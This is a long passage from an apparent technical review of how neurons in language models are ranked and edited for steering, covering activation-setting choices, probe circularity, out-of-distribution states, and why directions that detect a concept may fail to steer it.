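In the second test, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked coordinates and checked which word the model then predicted. An edit for tense succeeds if "makes" becomes "made", and fails if it becomes "make" or "prepared". They moved each coordinate towards its average for the other label, which worked far better than setting it to zero.

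Probeless now did best overall. For Spanish number in the last layer, it succeeded on 40 per cent of words by changing 80 coordinates, while Linear reached 23 per cent with 150 and Gaussian 16 per cent with 140. Of the nine results in the main comparison, Probeless had the highest success rate in five and Linear in four, by margins of up to 5 points. But Probeless never needed more coordinates than the others, and for English tense it needed 30, against 50 or 60 for Linear. It also caused more unrelated errors, which suggests that it picks coordinates the model uses for several purposes.

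Memorisation explains some of the reversal, because it improved Gaussian's probing results without improving its ranking. Redundancy may explain more of it. If two coordinates carry the same information, the second adds nothing to a probe, so a method that adds coordinates one at a time won't select it, but an intervention may need to change both. Antverg and Belinkov didn't test this.

Probeless also had a built-in advantage. The edit moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between its averages, and Probeless ranks by that same difference, so it picks the coordinates that the edit will move furthest. Its success is therefore better evidence that a ranking should match the intervention that follows it than that mean differences identify what the model uses. AP lacks this match because it doesn't measure how far boosting will move a neuron.

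### An older dispute about image networks

Researchers had already argued over selectivity in networks that classify images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity index:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activity on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activity over the other classes. The researchers then switched off units one at a time and measured how much the network's overall performance fell. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this drop was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for the CIFAR-10 image set it was −0.428, so switching off more selective units tended to reduce performance less, mostly because of the early layers.

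Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is switched off, but they objected to measuring damage that way. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, they switched off a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy went from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, while accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. An average over 365 classes hides such losses, because a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Selectivity was a good predictor of the damage to each unit's worst-affected class.

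Switching off a unit in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the training objective that penalised selectivity. The penalty raised one network's accuracy by more than 2 per cent. In another, it cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and almost to zero with a drop in accuracy of about 2 per cent. Training for more selectivity made the networks perform worse.

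Steering targets one concept at a time, so the class-by-class measure is the relevant one, and selective units do matter by that measure. But Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can recognise classes well with hardly any selective units, so a search for selective neurons may miss much of what a model uses.

### An audit of rankings

In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues tested rankings of "neuron rows" in language models by deleting the rows each ranking rated least important. If a ranking is right, this should barely affect the model's performance. Neuron rows are rows of weight matrices, not activations. Deleting one removes a single output of an attention or MLP matrix, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows. Some correspond to the neurons discussed here, since deleting a neuron's gate row fixes its activation at zero. Others produce outputs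 of attention or coordinates of what a block adds to the residual stream.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to the actual next tokens of a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The intact Llama model scored 10.6. Guessing evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

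One ranking used each row's mean absolute activation. Another used integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient over several steps from zero to the actual value. The perplexities after deletion were:

| Lowest-ranked rows deleted | Random order | Mean activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,647 | 4,175 | 13.3 |
| 10% | about 40,000 | 8,689 | 18.3 |
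| 30% | about 762,000 | about 140,000 | 97.8 |

The ranking by mean activation was almost perfectly stable, with a correlation of 0.994 between the order based on 8 text samples and the order based on 128. But deleting the 30 per cent it ranked lowest left the model worse than random guessing, so the ranking's stability is no evidence that it is correct. A perplexity of 98 is also poor, and the model's average score on eight standard tests fell from 0.67 to 0.38. Attribution was not always better than mean activation. In Gemma-3-12B, deleting the lowest 10 per cent by mean activation did no measurable harm, while deleting the lowest 10 per cent by integrated gradients raised perplexity from 19 to 57.

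Much of the gap in Llama comes from which layers lose rows. When Eswar and colleagues deleted random rows but kept the number per layer that integrated gradients had chosen, perplexity was 1,301, far below the 762,000 for a fully random choice. For layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method, deleting random rows in the same layers gave lower perplexity than deleting the method's own picks (459 against 830). Mean activation doesn't measure selectivity, because it doesn't compare a neuron's activation on one concept with its activation on anything else. The audit did not test AP, which might do better or worse.

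In a second experiment, they used rankings to make models refuse harmful requests. They took the difference between the logits of words that open a refusal and words that open a compliant answer, and looked for rows that shifted this difference towards compliance more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones. Deleting those rows in Llama-3.1-8B raised refusals of prompts about hate and crime from at most 49 per cent to between 82 and 95 per cent. The model refused at most 8 per cent of the harmless prompts. Deleting rows chosen by mean activation lowered refusals of hate prompts from 49 to 12 per cent. The choice of rows within a layer clearly mattered, since deleting rows selected by relevance propagation gave 81 per cent refusals on hate prompts, against 27 per cent for random rows in the same layers.

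Ranking rows based on the output therefore identified rows that changed it. However, the reported rates are the best from a grid of 36 settings. The edits also made the model refuse many more harmless requests that sound dangerous, and lowered its score on a school mathematics test by 22 to 34 points. For medical and legal prompts, the method had to delete so many rows that the model's general ability collapsed.

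The two attribution methods also chose largely different rows. Of all the rows that either method ranked in its top 1 per cent, only 3 to 6 per cent were chosen by both, yet editing either set produced refusals. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant and that many different sets of rows can produce it. A successful edit therefore shows that the chosen rows are sufficient, but not that the model depends on them or that the other rows play no part.

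## Setting the activations, and why the probe follows so easily

After ranking the neurons, a researcher has to decide what values to give them. Each of the usual options relies on a different assumption about what an activation means:

| Edit | New activation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing (ablation) | $0$ | A neuron at zero acts as if the concept were absent |
| Mean or median | Its typical value on reference texts | The neuron's variation from text to text doesn't matter |
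| Extreme percentile | Close to its highest or lowest recorded value | More activation means more of the concept, however many neurons change at once |
| Shift (translation) | $a_j + \alpha(\mu_j^{\text{target}} - \mu_j^{\text{source}})$ | Two concepts differ by the same amount whatever else the text contains |
| Rescaling | $(1+\alpha)\,a_j$ | The current value has the right sign but the wrong strength |

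Here $\mu_j$ is the neuron's mean activation on texts about a concept, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose a neuron averages 1 on sentences about sport and 3 on sentences about cooking, and has activations of 0.5 and 1.5 on two sport sentences. Overwriting both activations with the cooking mean sets them to 3, so the neuron no longer responds to the text. Shifting them by 2, the difference between the means, gives 2.5 and 3.5, which preserves the contrast between the two sentences.

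*Language Arithmetics* (2025) edits neurons selective for a language by adding each neuron's average activation for that language to its current value, on the grounds that adding is less destructive than overwriting. This can overshoot, because a neuron already at its average ends up at twice that value.

### Zeroing compared with shifting

Antverg and Belinkov compared zeroing and shifting coordinates of multilingual BERT's word vectors. For Spanish gender in layer 2, they edited the 50 coordinates that their Probeless method ranked highest. Shifting them changed the predicted word's gender and nothing else about it in 37 per cent of predictions. Zeroing them never did this, and caused errors of any kind in only 1 per cent of predictions.

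Zeroing generally had little effect. In most tests, zeroing about 400 of layer 2's 768 coordinates did not affect the output. With 600 or 700 zeroed, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation.

One likely reason is that zeroing might remove the information that a word is masculine, but it doesn't push the model towards feminine. The gap between 37 per cent and zero is also partly due to zeroing being a smaller edit. Antverg and Belinkov multiplied the difference between the averages by a coefficient that ran from 8 for the top-ranked coordinate down to 0 for the lowest, so the top coordinates landed far beyond the average for the other gender. Lower coefficients changed the attribute less often, and higher ones caused more unrelated errors. Even at 8, shifting the 50 coordinates made the intended change in 37 per cent of predictions and produced errors in 49 per cent.

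### When zero is not "off"

Zeroing an MLP neuron removes its write vector from the block's output. This switches the concept off only if the neuron normally contributes nothing when the concept is absent, which is often untrue in gated models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that the gate's output, after the Swish function, was positive only about 25 per cent of the time in text from seven languages. Of the neurons it identified as specific to English, 63 to 72 per cent had a negative average on English text. If a neuron's usual value is −0.2, setting it to zero raises it.

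Mondal and colleagues (2025) concluded that zero is not a true "off" value for language-specific neurons. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) gave three models prompts in Indonesian, set the neurons for another language to a fixed value, and counted how often this made the answer in that language more likely relative to the Indonesian one. Switching off English neurons should rarely favour the English answer, but setting them to zero did so in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Setting them to their 10th percentile, a low value, did so in only 5 to 34 per cent. The English neurons were probably below zero on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raised their activation slightly. Zero worked much better for Russian neurons, favouring the Russian answer in 3 to 19 per cent of cases.

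### Language neurons in cross-lingual tasks

Mondal and colleagues also found that editing language-specific neurons did not improve performance on cross-lingual tasks. Rahmanisa and colleagues later worked with six models, raising each such neuron's activation to its highest recorded average over a sentence. On three sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, boosting the neurons for the question's own language changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. Boosting those for a different language lowered it in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, by up to 7 points.

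Overwriting the activations might be to blame. Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, object that a constant discards the information about the input that the neuron's activation would have carried. They tested the mean-replacement method of Mondal and colleagues on two models and five tasks, and the ten results ranged from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of 0.45. Their method instead multiplies activations, slightly weakening neurons that several languages share and rescaling the language-specific ones by $1+\alpha$. This improved all ten results, by 0.2 to 5.3 points.

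However, $\alpha = -1$ worked best on story completion and question answering, the two tasks for which they discuss the setting in detail. The multiplier $1+\alpha$ is then zero, so the edit removes the language-specific neurons' contribution. The gains on these tasks therefore can't have come from preserving the neurons' variation. Weakening the shared neurons, the choice of layers, or removing the language-specific signal could explain them better. Pokharel and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ for each task.

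### The arithmetic of the probe's response

The probe's response to an edit follows directly from the formulas for the MLP block and the linear probe. If a researcher changes a set $S$ of neurons from $a_j$ to $a_j^*$, their separate effects on the residual vector add up to

$$\Delta h = \sum_{j \in S} (a_j^* - a_j)\,w_j$$

The probe's score for concept $c$, before the softmax, is $W_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $W_c$ is the probe's row of weights for that concept. The constant $b_c$ doesn't change, so

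$$\Delta s_c = \sum_{j \in S} (a_j^* - a_j)\,(W_c \cdot w_j)$$

Each neuron contributes the change in its activation times the dot product of the probe's weights with the neuron's write vector. This is exact if the probe reads the residual stream immediately after the edited block and at the same token position.

With thousands of neurons, small contributions can produce a large total. The layer 16 edit in the Big Five experiment covered about 4,300 neurons. If each moved the target's score by only 0.002, the total would be 8.6. Suppose the target started 5 points behind the true label. It would now lead by 3.6, and the softmax would give it 97 per cent of the probability shared between the two. (The value of 0.002 is an illustration. Harada and Hamada don't report the real contributions.)

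The total is this large only because all the contributions have the same sign. If each had the same size but a random sign, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be about $0.002 \times \sqrt{4300}$, or 0.13. Partial agreement would still produce a much larger total than that. With 60 per cent of the neurons raising the score and 40 per cent lowering it, the total would be 1.7.

The formula also explains why Harada and Hamada found that boosting and suppression had roughly additive effects on the probe. In a linear score, the effects of changing separate sets of neurons add exactly. The score also has no upper limit, so doubling every change in activation doubles the shift in the score, even if the resulting vector is unlike anything the model normally computes.

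### A partly circular test

The contributions tend to agree in sign because of how researchers choose the neurons and train the probe. Let $m$ be the difference between the average residual vector on a concept's texts and the average on other texts. One can split it into two parts:

$$m = m_0 + \sum_j \delta_j w_j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the difference in neuron $j$'s average activation between the two groups, the sum runs over all neurons in the layer, and $m_0$ comes from the attention part and earlier layers. Training a probe on the same labels means searching for a direction that separates the groups, and $m$ is usually a good one. Neurons with a high average precision mostly have a positive $\delta_j$. Boosting them therefore adds exaggerated versions of some terms in $m$, which is close to the pattern the probe learned to detect.

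In the Big Five experiment, the same 60 labelled statements were used to train the probes and select the neurons, and the edit was made in the layer that the probe read, with no other computation between them. A researcher could have calculated the probe's new answer from its weights, the write vectors and the recorded activations, without running the edited model. So a targeted success rate above 0.8 mainly shows that the edit was large enough and in the right direction, and gives very little evidence of how the model uses the concept.

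The circularity is only partial, because the neuron ranking didn't use the probe's weights. The edit would have failed if the selected write vectors had cancelled one another, or if the probe had relied mostly on $m_0$. Antverg and Belinkov criticise a more direct circularity, in which researchers use the same probe to rank neurons and to judge the ranking.

Using separate statements for the probe and the neurons would remove any agreement due to chance features of the 60 statements, but not the agreement that arises because both procedures target the same concept in the same layer.

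### States the model never reaches

In the Big Five experiment, boosting set each neuron close to its highest value on the target domain's 12 statements. The combination of these values is unrealistic, even though each is realistic on its own. Ignoring ties, each neuron peaks on one of the 12 statements, so an average statement has about 360 of the 4,300 neurons at their peak, while boosting sets all 4,300 close to their peaks at once.

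Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this problem arises more generally. In their simplest case, the model's natural states fill a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Two of these states are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the circle. They show that swapping coordinates between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural one unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. The states of neurons that tend to vary together don't fill such a box.

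Grant and colleagues also found the problem in practice. All three common methods they examined, including one that shifts activations by the difference between two means, produced internal states measurably different from natural ones. The edited models could still give the expected answers. Grant and colleagues stress that unnatural states don't automatically invalidate a result. If the unnatural part of a change lies in directions that don't affect later layers, it doesn't undermine a claim about the output. But an unnatural change can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use. The model might then give the expected answer for the wrong reason, or behave differently in situations that nobody tested.

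Extreme values may not be necessary. When Rahmanisa and colleagues used language neurons to favour answers in a chosen language, setting them to the median of their recorded sentence averages worked about as well as setting them to the maximum, with success rates of 91 and 92 per cent. But many individual results were at 100 per cent, which could hide an advantage for the maximum.

Moving activations a long way doesn't always cause damage either. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages for other languages, which moved them by about two standard deviations. The model became much worse at predicting text in the target language, with its average loss (the negative log of the probability it gave to each correct token) rising by 1.198. Moving the same number of random neurons in each layer equally far raised the loss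 by only 0.013. But these edits changed hundreds of neurons per language, while the whole-model Big Five edit set over 100,000 to their extremes. A large enough edit could do general damage whichever neurons it changed.

One way to reduce the risk is to restrict where the edit can move the activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the usual straight-line shift between two concepts with a path along the curved surface on which the model's natural activations lie. The straight-line shift generally leaves that surface.

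### Layers, token positions and gates

Whether an edit succeeds in changing the output can depend on where the researcher applies it. Pokharel and colleagues tested three ranges of layers in a 32-layer Llama model on a story-completion task. The unedited model scored 83.4 per cent. Editing layers 24 to 30 raised the score to 85.6, while editing layers 0 to 6 lowered it to 72.6 and editing layers 6 to 16 lowered it to 75.4. The middle range's result partly reflects a larger edit, because that range contains more layers, but the early and late ranges are the same size.

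When an edit overwrites activations in many layers at once, the overwritten neurons can't respond to changes in earlier layers. In the whole-model Big Five edit, at least 30 per cent of the neurons therefore couldn't pass on or reinforce the effects of edits in earlier layers.

If a researcher edits only the last token, later layers can still use attention to retrieve the original statement from earlier positions. *Language Arithmetics* edits every position in the sequence, while Antverg and Belinkov edited each word that had the relevant grammatical feature. Harada and Hamada applied their label edit at the first generation step, when the model normally processes the whole prompt, but they don't specify whether they edited every position or only the final token. They computed the percentiles from the final token, so the same values could be much less typical elsewhere in the prompt.

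In a gated MLP, the researcher also has to choose between setting the gate's input and setting the final activation, which is the gate's output multiplied by the other branch. Suppose the gate's input rises from 1 to 3. If the other branch is 2, the activation goes from 1.5 to 5.7 and the neuron adds more of its write vector, but if the other branch is −2, the activation goes from −1.5 to −5.7 and the neuron subtracts more of it. The edit makes the contribution stronger, but its sign still depends on the other branch. The edit can also flip the sign. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a slightly negative gate input gives a slightly negative output, so with a gate input of −1 and the other branch at −2, the activation is +0.5, and raising the gate's input to 3 changes it to −5.7.

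*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* found that the final activation was positive about 50 per cent of the time. Because positive and negative values offset each other, a neuron's average final activation differed much less between languages than its average gate output did. Replacing one language's average final activation with another's therefore made a smaller change. For neurons selected by their final activation, editing the gate's output damaged the target language 194 times as much as the others, while editing the final activation damaged it 97 times as much.

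Setting the final activation fully controls its sign, but a high positive value isn't always the right one. If the other branch is negative on every cooking sentence, the model normally subtracts the neuron's write vector when the text is about cooking. Raising the gate's input would strengthen this subtraction, whereas forcing the final activation to +5.7 would make the model add the vector instead. The edit therefore has to match the quantity the researcher used to select the neuron.

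Harada and Hamada rank neurons by a "pre-activation" value and define the percentiles on the same quantity, but they don't say which branch it comes from or where in the block they insert the new value. If they took percentiles of the gate's input and used them to replace the final activation, the new values would be on the wrong scale, and some would have the wrong sign.

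## Why a concept that can be read may not drive the output

Editing a set of neurons adds a vector to the residual stream. The probe readout depends on how much of that vector lies along the probe's weights, while the output depends on how much lies along the directions that later layers turn into differences between logits. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these two amounts can be almost unrelated.

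The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions agree, from 1 if they point the same way to 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a researcher pushes the residual vector 3 units along a probe's direction, and the cosine between that direction and the one that moves the output is 0.12. The probe registers the full 3 units, but the vector moves only 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 units along the output direction. Moving it 3 units along the output direction would require pushing 25 units along the probe's direction, and almost all of that push would go into other directions, where it could have other effects.

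### Good detectors and good pushes

A probe can settle on a direction that has little effect on the output because training only requires it to separate two groups of texts, and many directions can do that. Some of them separate the groups well because they cancel noise. For example, if one coordinate of the residual vector equals the amount of cooking in a text plus the text's length, and another equals the length alone, the best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves only the cooking. Its weights on the two coordinates are equal and opposite, although the second has nothing to do with cooking. Pushing the vector along the probe's direction raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, so half of the push (measured by squared magnitude) goes into making the text seem shorter.

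The mean difference, which is the average vector on cooking texts minus the average on other texts, avoids this problem. If the two groups have the same average length, it points along the first coordinate only. It works better for steering, although it detects cooking texts less accurately because variation in length now adds noise to the score.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this trade-off for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions from a noise-cancelling probe to the mean difference, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. They scored detection by AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher probe score than a random text without it. The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, compared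 with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But in all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was.

How well the probe's direction steered the model depended on the concept. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well. So a direction that detects a concept well can also steer the model well, but accurate detection doesn't guarantee this.

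*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives a more basic reason to distinguish a probe's weights from a push, which it describes as a type mismatch. The weights are a rule for turning a state into a score, whereas a push is a change in the state. Suppose someone multiplied one coordinate of the residual vector by 10 and adjusted the rest of the model so that it behaved as before. A push would then have to be 10 times as large in that coordinate to have the same effect, but the probe's weight on it would have to be a tenth as large to give the same score. Adding the probe's weights to the state therefore has an effect that depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

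Park and colleagues propose making the change in a different coordinate system, which represents the state as the average of the unembedding rows, weighted by each token's probability. They prove that this reaches the desired probe score with the smallest possible change to the output distribution, measured by a standard distance between distributions. The proof covers only vectors that go straight into a softmax, so it doesn't apply to edits of neurons in the middle of a network.

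### Questions about countries that don't exist

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report the cosine of 0.12 in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe had an AUC of 1.000, meaning it ranked every invented case above every real one. Yet the model made up an answer to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

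The probe may partly detect unusual spelling. The length of the name's input vector, before the model has computed anything, was enough to classify 83 per cent of the cases correctly. But one attention head separated obscure real entities from well-known ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the model represents how familiar a name is.

Galeone and colleagues used hand-picked words to find a direction that controls refusals. They averaged the unembedding rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built a detection direction the same way, contrasting cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and "There" with confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". This direction separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12. A second detector, the mean difference, was also nearly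 perfect. Its cosine was −0.06 with the refusal direction and only 0.11 with the first detector, so the two detectors were almost at right angles to each other.

The exact value of 0.12 probably means little, because the word lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and demote "The", while one promotes "It" and the other demotes it. If all the unembedding rows were equally long and at right angles, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and took the consistency as a sign of a stable property of language models. But they used the same word lists each time, which could explain the consistency. The broader finding, that the detectors are far from aligned with the refusal direction, doesn't depend on the exact value.

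Steering with the detectors gave mixed results. Adding the mean difference made refusals rarer, the opposite of the desired effect. Zeroing the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished invented from real entities didn't change the model's behaviour. However, adding the hand-picked detection direction in layers 20 to 25 cut made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent without causing a refusal on any of 50 real questions. "Failed control" is therefore too strong a description of that direction.

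The neuron result is the most similar to the Big Five edits, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Zeroing neurons that signal an invented entity should, if anything, make the model refuse less often, and it already refused only a minority of these questions. Boosting the neurons would have been a better test of control. The edit was also limited to layer 15, while the signal was spread over many layers, and layers 18 to 25 each added a similar amount to it. Layer 15 may have contributed too little for the edit to matter.

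### When one direction does both jobs

Galeone and colleagues contrast this with output format. When asked for data in JSON, Gemma always wrapped it in a code fence, a line of three backticks before and after. Unfenced JSON begins with an opening brace, so they subtracted the unembedding row for the backticks from the row for the brace. The resulting direction distinguished fenced from unfenced answers. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the fence from every answer to 32 arithmetic questions, while none of 100 random directions removed any fences.

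This success was nearly guaranteed, because the format depends on which of two tokens comes first, and the researchers constructed the direction to raise one token's logit relative to the other's. A mean-difference detector for the same format was almost orthogonal to that direction, just as the detectors for invented entities were almost orthogonal to the refusal direction.

For this reason, Galeone and colleagues warn against using the cosine to predict whether a behaviour can be steered. When they build the detector and the control direction independently, the cosine is close to zero both for format, which they can steer, and for invented entities, which they mostly can't. The cosine also doesn't predict what a model does without steering. Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused all the questions about invented entities, while Gemma answered most of them. They suggest testing instead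 whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The AUC of the steering direction was about 1 for format and about 0.7 for refusal, but two behaviours are too few to validate the test.

They also tried to bridge the gap by rotating the detection direction towards refusal:

$$d_{\mathrm{rot}}(\theta) = \cos\theta\; d_{\mathrm{det}} + \sin\theta\; d_{\mathrm{ref}\perp}$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{ref}\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction, rescaled to length 1. A rotation of 15 degrees keeps 97 per cent of the detection direction and adds 26 per cent of $d_{\mathrm{ref}\perp}$. This raises the cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to 0.37, so a push of 3 would move the vector 1.12 units along the refusal direction instead of 0.36.

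On a harder set of questions, this push raised refusals from 40 to 73 per cent on 30 questions about obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 per cent on 30 about subtler inventions such as "the Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused or missed only one more of 55 real questions than before. But Galeone and colleagues didn't test the unrotated direction on the harder set, so the improvement may have come from the push itself rather than the rotation. They did compare angles in a preliminary test with 20 invented entities, where the unrotated direction produced 85 per cent refusals and the 15-degree rotation 90 per cent, a difference of one question.

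### Three factors in a change of probability

Comparing a direction with unembedding rows leaves out everything that later layers do to a push. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, include this by working backwards from the output. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens associated with it. For refusal, these might include "cannot" and "won't". Let $r_v$ be 1 if token $v$ belongs to the concept and 0 otherwise. The concept's probability is then

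$$q = \sum_v r_v\, p_v$$

Now push the residual vector by a small amount $\delta$. To a first approximation, the logits change by

$$\Delta z \approx J\delta$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is a table of slopes. It gives the change in each logit per unit of change in each coordinate of the residual vector, including all the effects that pass through later layers. The softmax turns these logit changes into changes in probability:

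$$\Delta p_v \approx p_v\left(\Delta z_v - \overline{\Delta z}\right), \qquad \overline{\Delta z} = \sum_u p_u\, \Delta z_u$$

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding up the concept's tokens gives

$$\Delta q \approx \sum_v p_v\, r_v \left(\Delta z_v - \overline{\Delta z}\right)$$

This sum is the covariance between $r$ and $\Delta z$ under the distribution $p$. Like any covariance, it equals the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

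$$\Delta q \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(J\delta)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\mathrm{corr}_p(r,\,J\delta)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Capacity is the spread of the logit changes across tokens. It is zero if the push does not change the logits or raises them all equally. Responsiveness depends only on how probable the concept already is. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to the others.

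The earlier example of classifying a sentence shows how the factors interact. The model gave "sport" 67 per cent, "cooking" 24 and "finance" 9, and the aim is to raise "cooking":

| Change in the logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Predicted change in "cooking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cooking" +0.5 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.00 | +9 points |
| "cooking" +0.5, "sport" +1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.50 | −7 points |
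| All three +0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | Undefined | 0 |

The actual changes are +10, −7 and 0 points, so the approximation is good at this size. In the middle row, the push raises the logit of "cooking" by as much as in the top row and has more capacity, but "cooking" becomes less likely because the logit of "sport" rises more. So a neuron can raise the logit of the right word and still lower its probability.

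### How the starting probability limits an edit

Because $r_v$ is always 0 or 1, responsiveness has a simple form:

$$\sigma_p(r) = \sqrt{q\,(1-q)}$$

The output's sensitivity to an edit is highest when the concept has a probability of one half, and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. If an edit raises one token's logit by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, a probability of 0.02 becomes 0.05, and a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.64. The edit multiplies the token's odds by 2.7 in both cases, but the gain in probability is about seven times as large in the second.

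In this example, capacity is also lower for the rare token, because the spread of the logit changes is weighted by probability too. The three factors are therefore not independent, and an unlikely concept can be at a disadvantage on two of them.

This could account for part of the Big Five result. The prompt asked Llama 3 to name one of five domains, and the model may have put nearly all the probability on one answer. If the true label had a probability of 99 per cent and the others 0.25 per cent each, the target's responsiveness would be 0.05, a tenth of the maximum. The target's logit would have to rise by about 6 relative to the true label's before the answer changed. Extraversion might have been easy to induce because it started with a higher probability. Harada and Hamada don't report the probabilities before the edit, so readers can't check this from the paper, but the probabilities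 would be easy to measure.

An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker fits the same account. They pushed three models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. The models abstained 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers varied from one sample to the next, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they kept repeating the same wrong answer. In the first group, abstaining was probably already closer to the models' preferred response. A random push that disturbed neutral text equally also affected the first group more, though by at most 9 points.

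### Testing the decomposition

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts, such as geographic locations and expressions of trust, in models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. A language model wrote sentences that expressed each concept and neutral ones that did not. A token counted as belonging to a concept if it appeared in the concept's sentences but in none of the neutral ones. This rule is crude because an ordinary word can be missing from a few hundred neutral sentences by chance.

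The main experiment used 16,000 passages of web text. Each model was pushed along the mean difference for a concept, either at the last token or at one of the seven before it. The cases were then sorted by whether capacity, responsiveness and alignment were each in their highest or lowest quarter. When only capacity was low, the concept's probability rose 84 per cent less than when all three factors were high. When only responsiveness was low, it rose 95 per cent less. When only alignment was low, the push could make the concept less likely.

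Some of this result is guaranteed, because the researchers sorted the cases by the factors in a formula that approximates the effect they measured. The experiment shows that the approximation holds well enough for actual steering in real models, and that unfavourable values of the factors are common. Exactly one factor was low in 26 to 31 per cent of the cases they kept. These percentages would change with other concepts or cut-offs.

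Their other measurements show that low values are common because, at any given point in a text, the output is sensitive to relatively few directions. The median sensitivity was equivalent to 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1 per cent of the dimensions of the residual stream. Linear probes had 38 per cent more capacity than random directions, and mean differences had 90 per cent more. These advantages are small given how concentrated the sensitivity is.

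Alignment also varies widely between texts. For each context, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would promote a concept most efficiently. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction calculated for one context and used in another kept less than 10 per cent of its alignment in early layers and at most 40 per cent in later ones. Any fixed push, including one produced by always setting the same neurons to the same values, is therefore a compromise between contexts that need different pushes.

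The token position matters for similar reasons. In one experiment, researchers gave a model the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed its state towards green. The final position had the most capacity, but the alignment there was only 0.14, against 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Pushing at the earlier word had 3.2 times the predicted effect on the answer. Researchers who edit only the last token, as Harada and Hamada may have done, could be choosing a position where the output is sensitive but the push is poorly aligned.

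Shafran and Geva also ran a less circular test, on the quality of generated text. At each step, they steered only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect. Another language model scored the text for concept and fluency. Choosing positions this way beat choosing them at random in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44 per cent on average. The formula is therefore useful for more than predicting the single-token probabilities from which they derived it.

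### Probes confined to directions that matter

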